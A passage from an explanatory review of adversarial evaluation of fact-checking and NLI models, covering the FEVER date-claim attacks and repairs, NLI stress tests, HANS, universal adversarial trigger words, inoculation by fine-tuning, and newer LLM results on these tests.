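Barik, Hsu and Lee (2024), in *Evidence-Based Temporal Fact Verification*, also altered dates in FEVER claims by rule, but they reduced this problem by checking each new date against the dates in the gold evidence. Two assessors judged the labels correct for 97% of a sample of 300 claims. The other 3% should have been labelled "not enough info". One of these claims stated that the fashion model Ashley Graham appeared on a magazine cover in 2018, and the evidence described *Vogue* covers in 2017. The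 rule labelled the claim "refuted", but she could have appeared on a cover in both years.

### Results on the date claims

Thorne and colleagues analysed 94 date claims, all of which annotators had accepted as correct. The eight systems had an average label accuracy of 34.18% on these claims. Their average FEVER score was 27.53%, compared with about 58% on FEVER's ordinary test claims. The two sets contain different claims, so the dates may not explain the whole gap of about 31 points.

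An accuracy of 34% is about what random guessing among three labels would give, and it is probably worse than answering "refuted" every time. Half of the team's 258 date claims were refuted, so if the 94 claims had a similar mix, always answering "refuted" would have scored about 50%.

Hidey and colleagues break the results down by label, using raw potency.

| Correct label | Date claims | Raw potency (%) | Average FEVER score (%) |
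|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 49 | 59 | 41 |
| Refuted | 129 | 80 | 20 |
| Not enough info | 80 | 46 | 54 |

The low potency on "not enough info" is partly due to the scoring, since those claims need no evidence. The difference between supported and refuted claims is more informative. A system that matched the names and the event but gave little weight to the date would tend to answer "supported", and so would do worse on refuted claims. A tendency to answer "not enough info", like Papelo's, would lower scores on supported and refuted claims about equally. This explanation is a plausible guess, because the figures don't include the labels the systems chose.

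Failed searches seem to have mattered less. The average FEVER score was less than seven points below the label accuracy, so systems that chose the right label usually also found the evidence for it. Columbia's own system found the evidence for 79.59% of the date claims in the development half.

### Too few dates in the training data?

Hidey and colleagues found dates in 17.81% of FEVER's development claims and times of day or similar expressions in 0.22%. If dates are equally common in the training data, about 26,000 training claims contain one.

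Claims whose label depends on the date may be much rarer. Barik and colleagues point out that other details often decide the label of a FEVER claim that contains a date. One such claim gives the founding year of the football club DSV Leoben but is refuted because it calls the Austrian club Australian. A model trained on claims like this can learn to ignore the year.

An experiment on NLI models supports this explanation, at least for comparing dates. Thukral, Kukreja and Kavouras (2021), in *Probing Language Models for Understanding of Temporal Expressions*, used templates to make pairs such as "They got married in March" and "They got married before July". They tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa encoders fine-tuned on MultiNLI, where 36% of the development pairs contain time words. The models scored 52.75% and 51.57%, compared with 40.29% for always choosing the most common label.

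Accuracy was about 75% when the premise gave a fixed time, as in "at 12 PM", but only 28% when it gave an open range, as in "after 12 PM". Thukral and colleagues then trained both models on 16,980 pairs made in the same way from other sentences, and each reached more than 99.7%. Models trained on the hypothesis alone stayed at 40.29%, so cues in the hypothesis can't explain the improvement.

Subtraction was harder to learn. A second test, on which guessing would score 50%, paired sentences such as "The war lasted from 1939 to 1945" and "The war lasted for 6 years". Training raised RoBERTa from 54.32% to 91.86%, but DeBERTa only from 56.67% to 73.72%. Models that saw only the hypothesis reached 68.82% and 64.15%, partly by learning that very long durations were usually wrong. Such cues could therefore explain much of DeBERTa's improvement. Accuracy was lowest, at 66%, on durations calculated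 from years, the case closest to "4 years before 2005".

More training examples might therefore have taught the FEVER systems to handle "before 2008", and perhaps subtraction too, but might not have helped with other wordings. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) trained six language models on temporal questions from one benchmark at a time. Accuracy on the same benchmark rose by 6.8 to 23.1 points. Accuracy on another benchmark that supposedly tested the same skill changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points.

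### Repairing the labels with date rules

The Columbia team chose to calculate the dates outside the neural model, because Hidey and colleagues considered such models unreliable with numbers. The repaired system works in five steps:

1. It retrieves evidence sentences and predicts a label with a neural model based on BERT.
2. A separate program breaks the claim and the evidence sentences into tuples, each consisting of a verb and the phrases that belong to it.
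3. The system discards tuples without a date. If several evidence sentences remain, it uses the one that the neural model ranked highest.
4. It applies one of three rules to the dates. For a period with two dates, it checks whether the evidence date falls between them. For "x years before" or "x years after", it does the subtraction or addition and compares the result with the evidence date. For a plain "before", "after" or "in", it compares the two dates directly.
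5. The outcome of the rule overrides the neural model's label.

Hidey and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that the Latvian Soviet Socialist Republic was part of the Soviet Union "3 years after 2009". The system adds 3 to 2009 and gets 2012. The evidence gives 1991, the year the Soviet Union dissolved, so the system labels the claim "refuted".

This calculation gives the right answer here, but a single evidence date isn't enough for something that lasted decades. "3 years after 1980" gives 1983, which also differs from 1991, but the republic was still part of the Soviet Union in 1983. To label both claims correctly, a rule would need both the date the republic joined and the date it left.

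The rules can also compare dates that belong to different events. One of the team's claims is that Lady Gaga's album *Artpop* was a number-one record in the United States before 2010. The evidence gives 2011 as the year she began planning it. The rule correctly refutes the claim, since 2011 is not before 2010. But if the claim had been "before 2012", the same comparison would have wrongly supported it, because the album came out in 2013. None of the three rules converts "the first decade of the 21st century" into years.

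The repair nevertheless helped considerably. The table compares the team's first system with the repaired one on the development half of its own claims.

| Type of claim | Label accuracy (%) | Evidence recall (%) | FEVER score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten date | 30.99 → 53.52 | 79.59 → 79.59 | 27.46 → 42.25 |
| Dates from two pages | 3.33 → 3.33 | 10.34 → 13.79 | 0 → 0 |

Recall on the rewritten dates didn't change, so the improvement came from better labels and not from a better search. The date rules may not explain all of the improvement, because Hidey and colleagues also replaced the neural model that chose sentences and labels. To measure the effect of the rules separately, they tested the repaired system without them on every team's development claims. The FEVER score fell from 43.36% to 41.91%, and label accuracy fell by about three points.

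The loss of 1.45 points and the gain of nearly 15 points on date claims have different denominators. Over all 1,174 development claims, 1.45 points is 17 claims. The percentages for the rewritten dates fit a set of 142 claims, so the gain there is 21 claims. For label accuracy, removing the rules reduced the number of correct labels by 35, and the whole gain on rewritten dates was 32. Hidey and colleagues don't report which claims the removal affected, but date rules are unlikely to change many labels on claims without dates, so the rules could easily account for most of the improvement.

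Even after the repair, the system's label accuracy was only 53.52%. If half of these claims were refuted, always answering "refuted" would score 50%.

Both versions failed on claims that required dates from two pages. One example is the claim that the most valuable player of the 1976 Canada Cup, an ice hockey tournament, was older than the tournament. The repaired system found the pages for the tournament and for the player, Bobby Orr, but didn't compare his birth year, 1948, with the tournament's first year, 1976. It found the full evidence for only 13.79% of claims of this kind.

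Across all the attacks, the repair raised the system's resilience from 32.92% to 36.61%, still just below Papelo's 37.31%. Kim and Allan (2019), in *FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg*, report a much larger improvement, from 32.92% to 68.80%, but they seem to have compared the original system's resilience with the repaired system's FEVER score on ordinary claims. That score had risen only from 67.08% to 68.80%.

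### How the other attacks compare

The contest ranked whole entries and not single attacks. Potency in this table includes the correction for faulty claims.

| Entry | Main method | Test claims | Correctness rate (%) | Potency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | Claims generated with GPT-2 | 79 | 84.81 | 66.83 |
| Columbia | Seven attacks, including dates | 501 | 81.44 | 55.79 |
| Kim and Allan | Area template and hand-written claims | 102 | 64.71 | 51.54 |
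| Organisers' baseline | Regular-expression rules | 498 | 82.33 | 49.68 |

Papelo's team also entered an attack, with a potency of 64.79%, but all its claims were "not enough info", so it didn't qualify.

The date attack was probably stronger than Columbia's overall result suggests. If annotators accepted date claims at the same rate as the team's other claims, its potency would be about 59%. The attack also took little work, since rules generated the claims. The TMLab team had GPT-2, an early language model, write claims from the text of two linked Wikipedia pages, but people then had to label each claim and add the evidence by hand. The systems' average FEVER score on 44 of these generated claims was 38.07%, so the generated claims were easier than the date claims. But every system scored zero on TMLab's nine paraphrased claims.

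Kim and Allan's main attack was a template for comparing areas. If region A is part of region B, and B is smaller than C, then A must be smaller than C. One resulting claim is "The area of Nerva, Spain is larger than the area of Madhya Pradesh." To refute it, a system needs three facts:

- Nerva is in the province of Huelva.
- Huelva has an area of 10,148 km².
- Madhya Pradesh has an area of 308,252 km².

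All eight systems had a FEVER score of zero on the 38 claims of this type that Thorne and colleagues analysed, and their average label accuracy was 16.12%. Kim and Allan's submission had 50 supported and 50 refuted area claims and none labelled "not enough info", so a system that always answered "supported" or always answered "refuted" would have been right about half the time. The systems probably answered "not enough info" to most of them, as Kim and Allan had predicted. The claim doesn't mention Huelva, which makes the second fact hard to find. A system may therefore fail on this template because it didn't find the evidence, whereas the date attack leaves most of the evidence easy to find and tests the comparison more directly.

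Kim and Allan's low correctness rate was largely due to another attack, in which they took Wikipedia sentences containing "it is not clear" and labelled the related claims "not enough info". Annotators accepted only 3 of 20 from that attack, but 36 of 47, or 77%, from the area template. Kim and Allan report a rate of 40% for the area template, which doesn't match their own counts.

People can easily mislabel claims about dates, as Kim and Allan do in one of their hand-written examples. The claim is that nobody has been executed in the Republic of Ireland since 1960, and the evidence describes the last execution there, in 1954. They label the claim "refuted", but the evidence supports it.

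### Date errors in newer models

Date arithmetic still causes errors in 2026, mainly in smaller models and on calculations harder than "4 years before 2005". Models have improved most at simple comparisons of years, which fine-tuned encoders failed almost completely in 2021. One template in *LoNLI* (2021) pairs the premise "Mark was born in 2007 and Mike was born in 1987" with the contradictory hypothesis "Mark was born earlier than Mike". BERT labelled 0.2% of such pairs correctly and RoBERTa none. Guessing would have done far better, so the models must have been systematically wrong. They did much better when words gave the order. RoBERTa scored 96% on pairs like "Kate has lunch followed by a meeting" and "The meeting is before lunch".

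By 2025, large models could handle this kind of question with a few examples in the prompt. *ChronoSense* (2025) tests 13 relations between time periods, such as "before", "during" and "overlaps". With three examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 97% on "before" and 98% on "during", and averaged 95% overall. The much smaller Mistral-7B averaged 49%.

Changing how a question refers to a year can cause errors even when the model can do the arithmetic. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) replaced years in factual questions with phrases like "17 years ago". Asked which team the footballer Bernardo Corradi played for in 2006, one model answered Fiorentina. When the question used "17 years ago" instead, it answered Inter Milan. The six models they tested lost 28 to 50% of their correct answers, although all of them could work out what year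 it was five years ago.

This resembles the arithmetic rewrite, but the models had to answer from memory, with no evidence to read. The year may have helped them recall the fact, in which case the loss is not a failure of arithmetic. The figures also leave out any answers that became correct after the change, so they overstate the net loss.

Another possible cause is how models split text, since a year like 2034 can become four separate digits. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events in five languages. Splitting was the stronger predictor of errors in languages with little training data, such as Hausa. In English and other well-resourced languages, accuracy depended more on whether the models' internal representations placed years in order along a line. The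 prompts asked for a final answer without worked steps, and GPT-4o got 54.3% of the English questions right.

Some recent small models still get many harder calendar questions wrong. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) covers cases where ordinary addition gives the wrong answer. For example, on the night the clocks go forward, the minute after 1:59 AM is 3:00 AM. On 500 realistically worded questions, GPT-5-nano scored 73.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 57.8%. More than 95% of both models' answers were in a valid format, so formatting explains few of these errors. However, the 128-token limit on each answer left the models little room to write out their working.

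Language models, including some small ones, now add and subtract ordinary periods of time much more reliably. *Time as Structure* (2026) uses chains of deadlines, in which each date is a certain time after the one before. The test changes the first date, so the model has to recalculate all the others. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 got 97% of the first dates in the chain right and 93% of the third, while the older Llama 3.1 8B got 11% and 3%. Since "4 years before 2005" takes only one subtraction, the strongest models of 2026 are unlikely to get it wrong, although none of these tests gives them rewritten FEVER claims together with the evidence.

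*Time as Structure* also includes a program that calculates the dates by rule, much like the Columbia team's repair, and it scored 100% at every step. Such a program always gets the arithmetic right, but it needs the right dates to start from. The Columbia rules could start from the wrong date, as when they treated the year Lady Gaga began planning *Artpop* as the year it reached number one.

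## Tests aimed at word overlap and added negation words

Thorne and Vlachos built their FEVER rules around common sentence forms, so the errors had several possible explanations. In 2018 and 2019, two groups working on NLI instead started with a suspected shortcut and wrote templates that should cause errors in any model that used it. The models they tested are obsolete, but researchers still test large language models with versions of both sets of templates.

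### Six stress tests

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) first sorted 100 MultiNLI errors by likely cause. The errors came from one good model, an LSTM by Yixin Nie and Mohit Bansal. Word overlap accounted for 29% of them. The model answered "entailment" because the two sentences shared many words, or "neutral" because an entailed hypothesis shared few with the premise. In another 13%, the model apparently answered "contradiction" because of a word such as "no" or "not". About a quarter of the errors had no obvious cause.

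They then wrote rules that generate a large test for each of six weaknesses.

| Test | Rule | Example | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Replace a word with its opposite and pair the two versions | "I love the Cinderella story" / "I hate the Cinderella story" | contradiction |
| Numerical | Change a number, add "more than" or "less than", or both | "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" / "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement" | depends on the numbers |
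| Word overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true" | unchanged |
| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true" | unchanged |
| Length | Add "and true is true" five times to the premise | | unchanged |
| Spelling | Swap two letters in a word, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard | "teh" for "the" | unchanged |

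The antonym and numerical tests require an inference. In the example about Tim, the premise entails the hypothesis because 350 is less than 750. Swapping the two sentences gives a neutral pair, since someone with less than 750 pounds may or may not have 350. Changing 350 to another number, or writing "less than 350", gives a contradiction. At least two of three annotators agreed with the label on 91% of sampled numerical pairs and 86% of sampled antonym pairs. Antonym substitution fails in sentences like "They can change the tone of people's voice yes", where replacing "yes" with "no" doesn't clearly contradict the original.

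The word-overlap, negation and length tests rely on the fact that using "and" to add a statement that is always true does not change what a sentence means. If *h* is the hypothesis and ⊤ is the added statement, *h* ∧ ⊤ is equivalent to *h*, so the label stays the same. The "not" in "and false is not true" therefore does not affect the label, whereas the "not" in the FEVER rules reversed it. If a model changes its answer, it is reacting to the wording, because the meaning is the same.

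Each of the six models in the table below turns the two sentences into separate lists of numbers and then compares the lists. The first four are published systems, and the last two are simple baselines. The figures are accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 33.

| Model | MultiNLI | Antonym | Numerical | Overlap | Negation | Length | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal's LSTM | 74.2 | 15.1 | 21.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 | 51.1 |
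| LSTM with gated attention | 73.7 | 11.6 | 30.3 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 | 68.3 |
| RiverCorners | 71.3 | 36.4 | 30.2 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 66.6 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
| Plain LSTM | 70.2 | 13.2 | 31.3 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 65.0 |
| Sum of word vectors | 63.5 | 6.3 | 30.3 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 | 60.3 |

Most models did far worse than guessing on antonyms. The two sentences in each antonym pair differ by one word, so they overlap almost completely, and on average 86% of the errors were wrong answers of "entailment". The numerical pairs also share nearly all their words. On these pairs, 78% of the errors common to the plain LSTM and Nie and Bansal's model were also wrong answers of "entailment".

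Models did better on antonym pairs that were familiar from training. Naik and colleagues compared the pairs that both the best and the worst model handled correctly with those that both got wrong. About 90% of the first group had appeared in contradictions in the training data, compared with only 57% of the second.

### How much of the loss is due to "not"?

The name of the word-overlap test is misleading, because adding "and true is true" lowers the overlap between the two sentences. The models' errors were consistent with treating low overlap as a sign of neutrality. Wrong answers of "neutral" made up 38.5% of the plain LSTM's errors on ordinary MultiNLI pairs and 83.2% on the word-overlap test. The share rose similarly for four of the other five models, but only from 33% to 43% for Nie and Bansal's model.

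If the models had simply linked "not" with "contradiction", the negation test should have made them wrongly choose that label more often. Naik and colleagues found no such increase. Wrong "neutral" answers again became more common, and the researchers concluded that the lower word overlap had a stronger effect than the negation word.

Across the six models, accuracy fell by an average of about 17 points when the added clause was "and true is true" and about 23 points when it was "and false is not true". The first clause, which has no negation word, produced nearly three-quarters of the loss seen with the second. The remaining six points may come from "not", but the second clause also contains "false" and is one word longer. So a low score on this test is weak evidence that a model uses "not" as a cue for contradiction.

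### HANS and its three heuristics

A more direct test of word overlap keeps the overlap complete and varies the correct answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* with HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which nearly every hypothesis uses only words from its premise. They targeted three heuristics, or rules of thumb, that a model might have learned. In the templates below, N stands for a noun, V for a verb and P for a preposition.

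| Heuristic | A premise supposedly entails | Template | Example of a false inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made from its words | The N₁ V the N₂ → The N₂ V the N₁ | The doctor visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The N₁ P the N₂ V → The N₂ V | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause within it | If the N₁ V₁, the N₂ V₂ → The N₁ V₁ | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

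The visit example keeps every word but reverses who visited whom. In the dancing example, "the actor danced" appears word for word in the premise, but the subject of "danced" is the doctor, and "near the actor" only gives the doctor's position. "The artist slept" is a complete clause of its premise, but the word "if" leaves open whether the artist slept.

A hypothesis that is a complete clause from the premise is also an unbroken run of the premise's words, and any such run overlaps fully with the premise. McCoy and colleagues therefore kept the three groups apart, so that no lexical-overlap hypothesis is also an unbroken run and no subsequence hypothesis is also a complete clause. Each heuristic has five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it fails, with 1,000 pairs per template. For example, the lexical-overlap heuristic is right that "The judge was paid by the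 actor" entails "The actor paid the judge".

The heuristics work well on the training data. MultiNLI has 2,419 training pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and 2,158 of them (89%) are entailments. The figure is about 95% when the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words or a complete clause from the premise. In 133 of the 261 counterexamples to lexical overlap, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn a separate rule for these and keep the heuristic. Getting the other counterexamples wrong barely affects its training accuracy, because all 2,419 pairs make up only about 0.6% of the training set.

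McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI: decomposable attention, ESIM, BERT and SPINN, which combines words in the order given by a grammatical parse. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so both "neutral" and "contradiction" count as non-entailment. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Model | MultiNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
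|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT averages 55% accuracy over the whole of HANS, and the other models average 50 or 51%. The results split by label show that the models answered "entailment" almost every time, which the averages alone do not distinguish from guessing. The FEVER results for negated claims were not split by label.

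BERT did make some exceptions, correctly rejecting about half of the inferences from "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" to "The doctor resigned". But it accepted every inference to "The lawyer danced", which doesn't follow either. It also accepted every inference that swapped subject and object. McCoy and colleagues think BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, because the same version does well at matching verbs to their subjects. More likely, BERT hadn't learned from MultiNLI that the difference matters for entailment.

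HANS alone can't prove that overlap caused the answers, because it has no pairs with low overlap for comparison. A model that defaulted to "entailment" on any odd sentence, much as the fact-checking system Athene defaulted to "supported", would get the same scores. The stress tests make that explanation unlikely, because models moved towards "neutral" in those tests when odd wording reduced the overlap.

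People found HANS fairly hard too. Workers on Mechanical Turk averaged 76%, compared with 92% on MultiNLI, and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers' 76% excludes 105 of the original 200 participants, who had failed simple control questions. Some sentences, such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", are easy to misread. But the workers scored 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on the others, so their accuracy was far more balanced than the models'.

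### One word in front of the hypothesis

An attacker can use a program to search for a shortcut instead of guessing at one. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a single word that would cause errors when placed before any SNLI hypothesis. Their program starts with "the" and repeatedly replaces it. To choose replacements, it uses the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would alter the output, to estimate which words would most increase the probability of a chosen wrong label. They ran the search on decomposable attention and ESIM, then tested the words on a version of decomposable attention that used ELMo word representations, which vary with context.

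| Correct label | Added word | ESIM (%) | Decomposable attention (%) | The same with ELMo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | nobody | 89.49 → 0.03 | 89.46 → 0.15 | 90.88 → 0.50 |
| Entailment | championship | 89.49 → 0.83 | 89.46 → 0.06 | 90.88 → 0.77 |
| Neutral | nobody | 84.62 → 0.53 | 79.71 → 8.45 | 83.04 → 13.61 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 86.31 → 73.31 | 84.80 → 70.93 | 85.17 → 60.67 |

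With "nobody" in front, decomposable attention labelled 99.43% of the entailed pairs as contradictions. That label may be reasonable, because a reader might take "Nobody there are animals outdoors" as a denial. "Championship" is better evidence of a fault in the model because it denies nothing, yet it lowered accuracy just as much.

The triggers match surface cues in SNLI. Wallace and colleagues confirmed the link by skipping the trigger search and adding words strongly associated with contradiction. The decomposable attention model's accuracy on entailed pairs fell to 2.26% with "no", 3.77% with "naked" and 1.45% with "tv".

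No trigger lowered accuracy much on contradiction examples. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict "entailment" only when the premise and hypothesis share many words, and one fixed word can't create that overlap with thousands of different premises.

### Do a few examples repair the failure?

People don't normally end a sentence with "and false is not true", and HANS consists largely of sentences in which lawyers, actors and senators interact. A model may therefore fail only because it has never seen such sentences. In that case the problem is the training data, and the model may be able to learn the right answer.

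Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to find out why a model fails a difficult test. They take a model trained on MultiNLI, fine-tune it on a small number of examples from the test, and measure its accuracy on the rest of the test and on MultiNLI. If the model does well on both, the original data probably lacked such examples. If neither score changes, the model probably has a deeper weakness. If its MultiNLI score falls, the two datasets conflict, for instance because the same word goes with different labels in each. They applied this method to two models, ESIM and decomposable attention.

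| Stress test | Gap after further training | Accuracy on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | almost closed | maintained |
| Negation | almost closed | maintained |
| Spelling | mostly remains | maintained |
| Length | mostly remains | maintained |
| Numerical | closed | falls substantially |

ESIM needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MultiNLI's training set, to close more than 90% of the gap on the word-overlap and negation tests. Spelling errors remained a problem even for a version of ESIM that also processed words letter by letter. On the length test, ESIM had initially lost only 2.5 points, so there was little to recover.

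The numerical result looks like rapid progress in arithmetic, but Liu and colleagues found a simpler explanation. Three rules that ignore the numbers label 82% of the test correctly:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
2. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral".
3. If only the premise contains one, answer "entailment".

(Naik and colleagues say the premise and hypothesis should be swapped in the last two rules, but the shortcut works equally well in either direction.) A high score after training is therefore weak evidence that a model can compare numbers. The antonym test is useless for inoculation because every pair in it is a contradiction, so a model only has to learn to give that answer.

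The repair of the negation test may be equally shallow, since the extra examples and the test contain the same added clause. Naik and colleagues had already tried a different clause, after retraining two models on MultiNLI plus a copy of every training example with "and false is not true" attached. The plain LSTM then scored 68.9% on the negation test, but only 49.0% when the clause was "and green is not red", so it had learned to ignore one phrase. Nie and Bansal's model scored only 49.3% even on the phrase it had trained on.

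HANS allows a stricter check because it has 30 templates. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI, about 8% of its size. BERT and ESIM then scored about 100% on all parts of HANS, and BERT's MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. Decomposable attention still scored 26% on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs. More examples can't fix this failure because the model has no information about word order.

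They then left some templates out of the training data and tested the models on those. BERT's results varied widely:

| Template missing from training | Example | BERT's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped, not entailed | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 100 |
| Phrase after the subject, not entailed | The managers near the scientist shouted. → The scientist shouted. | 39 |
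| Passive, not entailed | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0 |
| Passive, entailed | The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | 0 |

The two passive results come from separate experiments. When BERT had seen only entailed passives, it also labelled all non-entailed passives "entailment", and when it had seen only non-entailed passives, it made the opposite mistake. It had linked the passive form to a label regardless of who did what. The perfect score on swapped subjects shows that some of the training carried over. The training also helped somewhat outside HANS. On short comparisons where the hypothesis reverses the two things compared, such as a cat and a dog, accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73%, but on longer comparisons it rose only from 26% to 33%.

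### The same training, different results

Chance in training also affects HANS scores. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, but they ranged from 5% to 55% on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs of HANS. On pairs with subject and object swapped, they ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%, so BERT's score of 0% in the original HANS study was partly bad luck.

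According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, a 2023 follow-up, the 100 models fall into two groups, one that makes some use of sentence structure and one that treats sentences more or less as unordered collections of words. Scores on MultiNLI's ordinary test pairs don't distinguish the two groups. BERT could evidently learn a better strategy from the same data, but nothing in the data made it do so reliably.

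However, no run scored above 4% on non-entailed passives, and the best run scored 14% on the non-entailed subsequence pairs as a whole.

Results are still unstable in newer attempts to remove the shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for shortcuts in the training data and then trains BERT to rely on them less. Accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, while MultiNLI accuracy fell by only about one point. But the 54.3% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of almost 19 points, so the result of a single run could easily be misleading.

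### Large language models on both tests

Large language models do much better on HANS than BERT did, but clauses that add no information can still mislead them. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on samples from HANS and a version of the negation test. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four of these models with no examples in the prompt. The last six columns are for HANS.

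| Model | MultiNLI | MultiNLI with idle negation | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 54.3 | 96.7 | 95.8 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 53.1 | 81.3 | 88.6 | 77.9 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4 | 38.1 | 53.9 | 57.9 | 48.8 | 96.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
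| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3 | 54.6 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 95.9 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 |

GPT-4 had no trouble with swapped subjects and objects but lost 31 points when a clause containing a negation word followed the hypothesis. LLaMA2-Chat-13B, much like BERT, accepted nearly every false inference of the subsequence and constituent types, but the added clause didn't lower its already poor score. Passing one of these tests is evidently weak evidence that a model will pass the other. Mistral-7B did better on non-entailed pairs than on entailed ones, partly because two of the three possible answers count as non-entailment. A model that guessed at random among the three would score 33% on entailed pairs and 67% on non-entailed ones.

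GPT-4's 31-point loss needs some caution, because not all the added clauses were plainly true. Yuan and colleagues chose at random from six, including "and green is not red" but also "and nothing comes from nothing" and "and history never change". A careful reader might well dispute the last two, which should appear in a third of the test. They could change the correct label only for entailed and neutral pairs, because a hypothesis that already contradicts the premise still does so with a clause added. If the three labels are equally common, the disputed clauses could affect about 22% of the test, so at least nine of the 31 points must have another cause.

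Clauses without a negation word also lowered accuracy. GPT-4 scored 67.4% when phrases such as "and red is red" appeared five times in various positions. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the loss of accuracy from the negation clauses but didn't eliminate it. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 83.0% on ordinary pairs and 67.3% with the clauses.

Adding examples without worked reasoning to the prompt sometimes worsened performance. With three ordinary MultiNLI examples, the largest LLaMA2 model's score rose from 66.9% to 100% on entailed lexical-overlap pairs but fell from 40.7% to 3.6% on non-entailed ones, a pattern seen earlier with BERT. The examples were a random sample, so a different three might have had a different effect.

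*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, without examples in the prompt, scored 82% overall on HANS and 91% on MultiNLI. The paper's fine-tuned BERT models averaged 52% on HANS and answered "entailment" on 94.7% of it. Giving GPT-4o a diagram of each sentence's meaning, showing who did what to whom, raised its HANS score to 87% but lowered its MultiNLI score to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences, so the model answered "non-entailment" more often, which helps on HANS. Because a higher total can come from a new bias, the entailment and non-entailment halves of HANS still need separate scores.

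GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, and newer ones may score higher than its 82%. Ordinary MultiNLI scores are a poor guide to how they would do. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), the reasoning model Grok 4.7 scored 71.8%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 74.2% and Mistral Large 3 80.7%, all below a fine-tuned RoBERTa at 87.8%. GPT-4o scored 81.5% there, nearly ten points less than Min and colleagues measured with a different prompt and scoring method. RoBERTa has learned the habits of MultiNLI's annotators, while a prompted model has to infer where they drew the line between "neutral" and the other labels, so a difference of a few points between two language models means little.

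Fine-tuning a language model on MultiNLI can also make it rely on word overlap again. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) trains LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MultiNLI, with and without written guidance about the task. The guidance improved their HANS scores, mostly on the non-entailed pairs.

Newer tests of sentence structure use harder sentences than HANS. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) asks questions about plausible and implausible sentences with clauses nested inside one another. If a sentence describes something likely, a model can often guess who did what without following the grammar. HANS deliberately excludes this help, since a lawyer is as likely to visit a doctor as the other way round. At the fourth level of complexity in the 2025 test, models that answered immediately got 70.2% of the easy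 questions right for plausible sentences and 37.3% for implausible ones. Models that reasoned first got 91.0% and 74.7%, about half the gap.

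## Negation that changes the correct answer

A model can ignore the "not" in "and false is not true" and still answer correctly. When the "not" changes the answer, the model has to work out what the word negates and how that bears on the claim. In the simplest case, the premise and the claim each affirm or deny that the same event happened.

| | Claim: Anna locked the gate | Claim: Anna did not lock the gate |
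|---|---|---|
| Premise: Anna locked the gate | true | false |
| Premise: Anna did not lock the gate | false | true |

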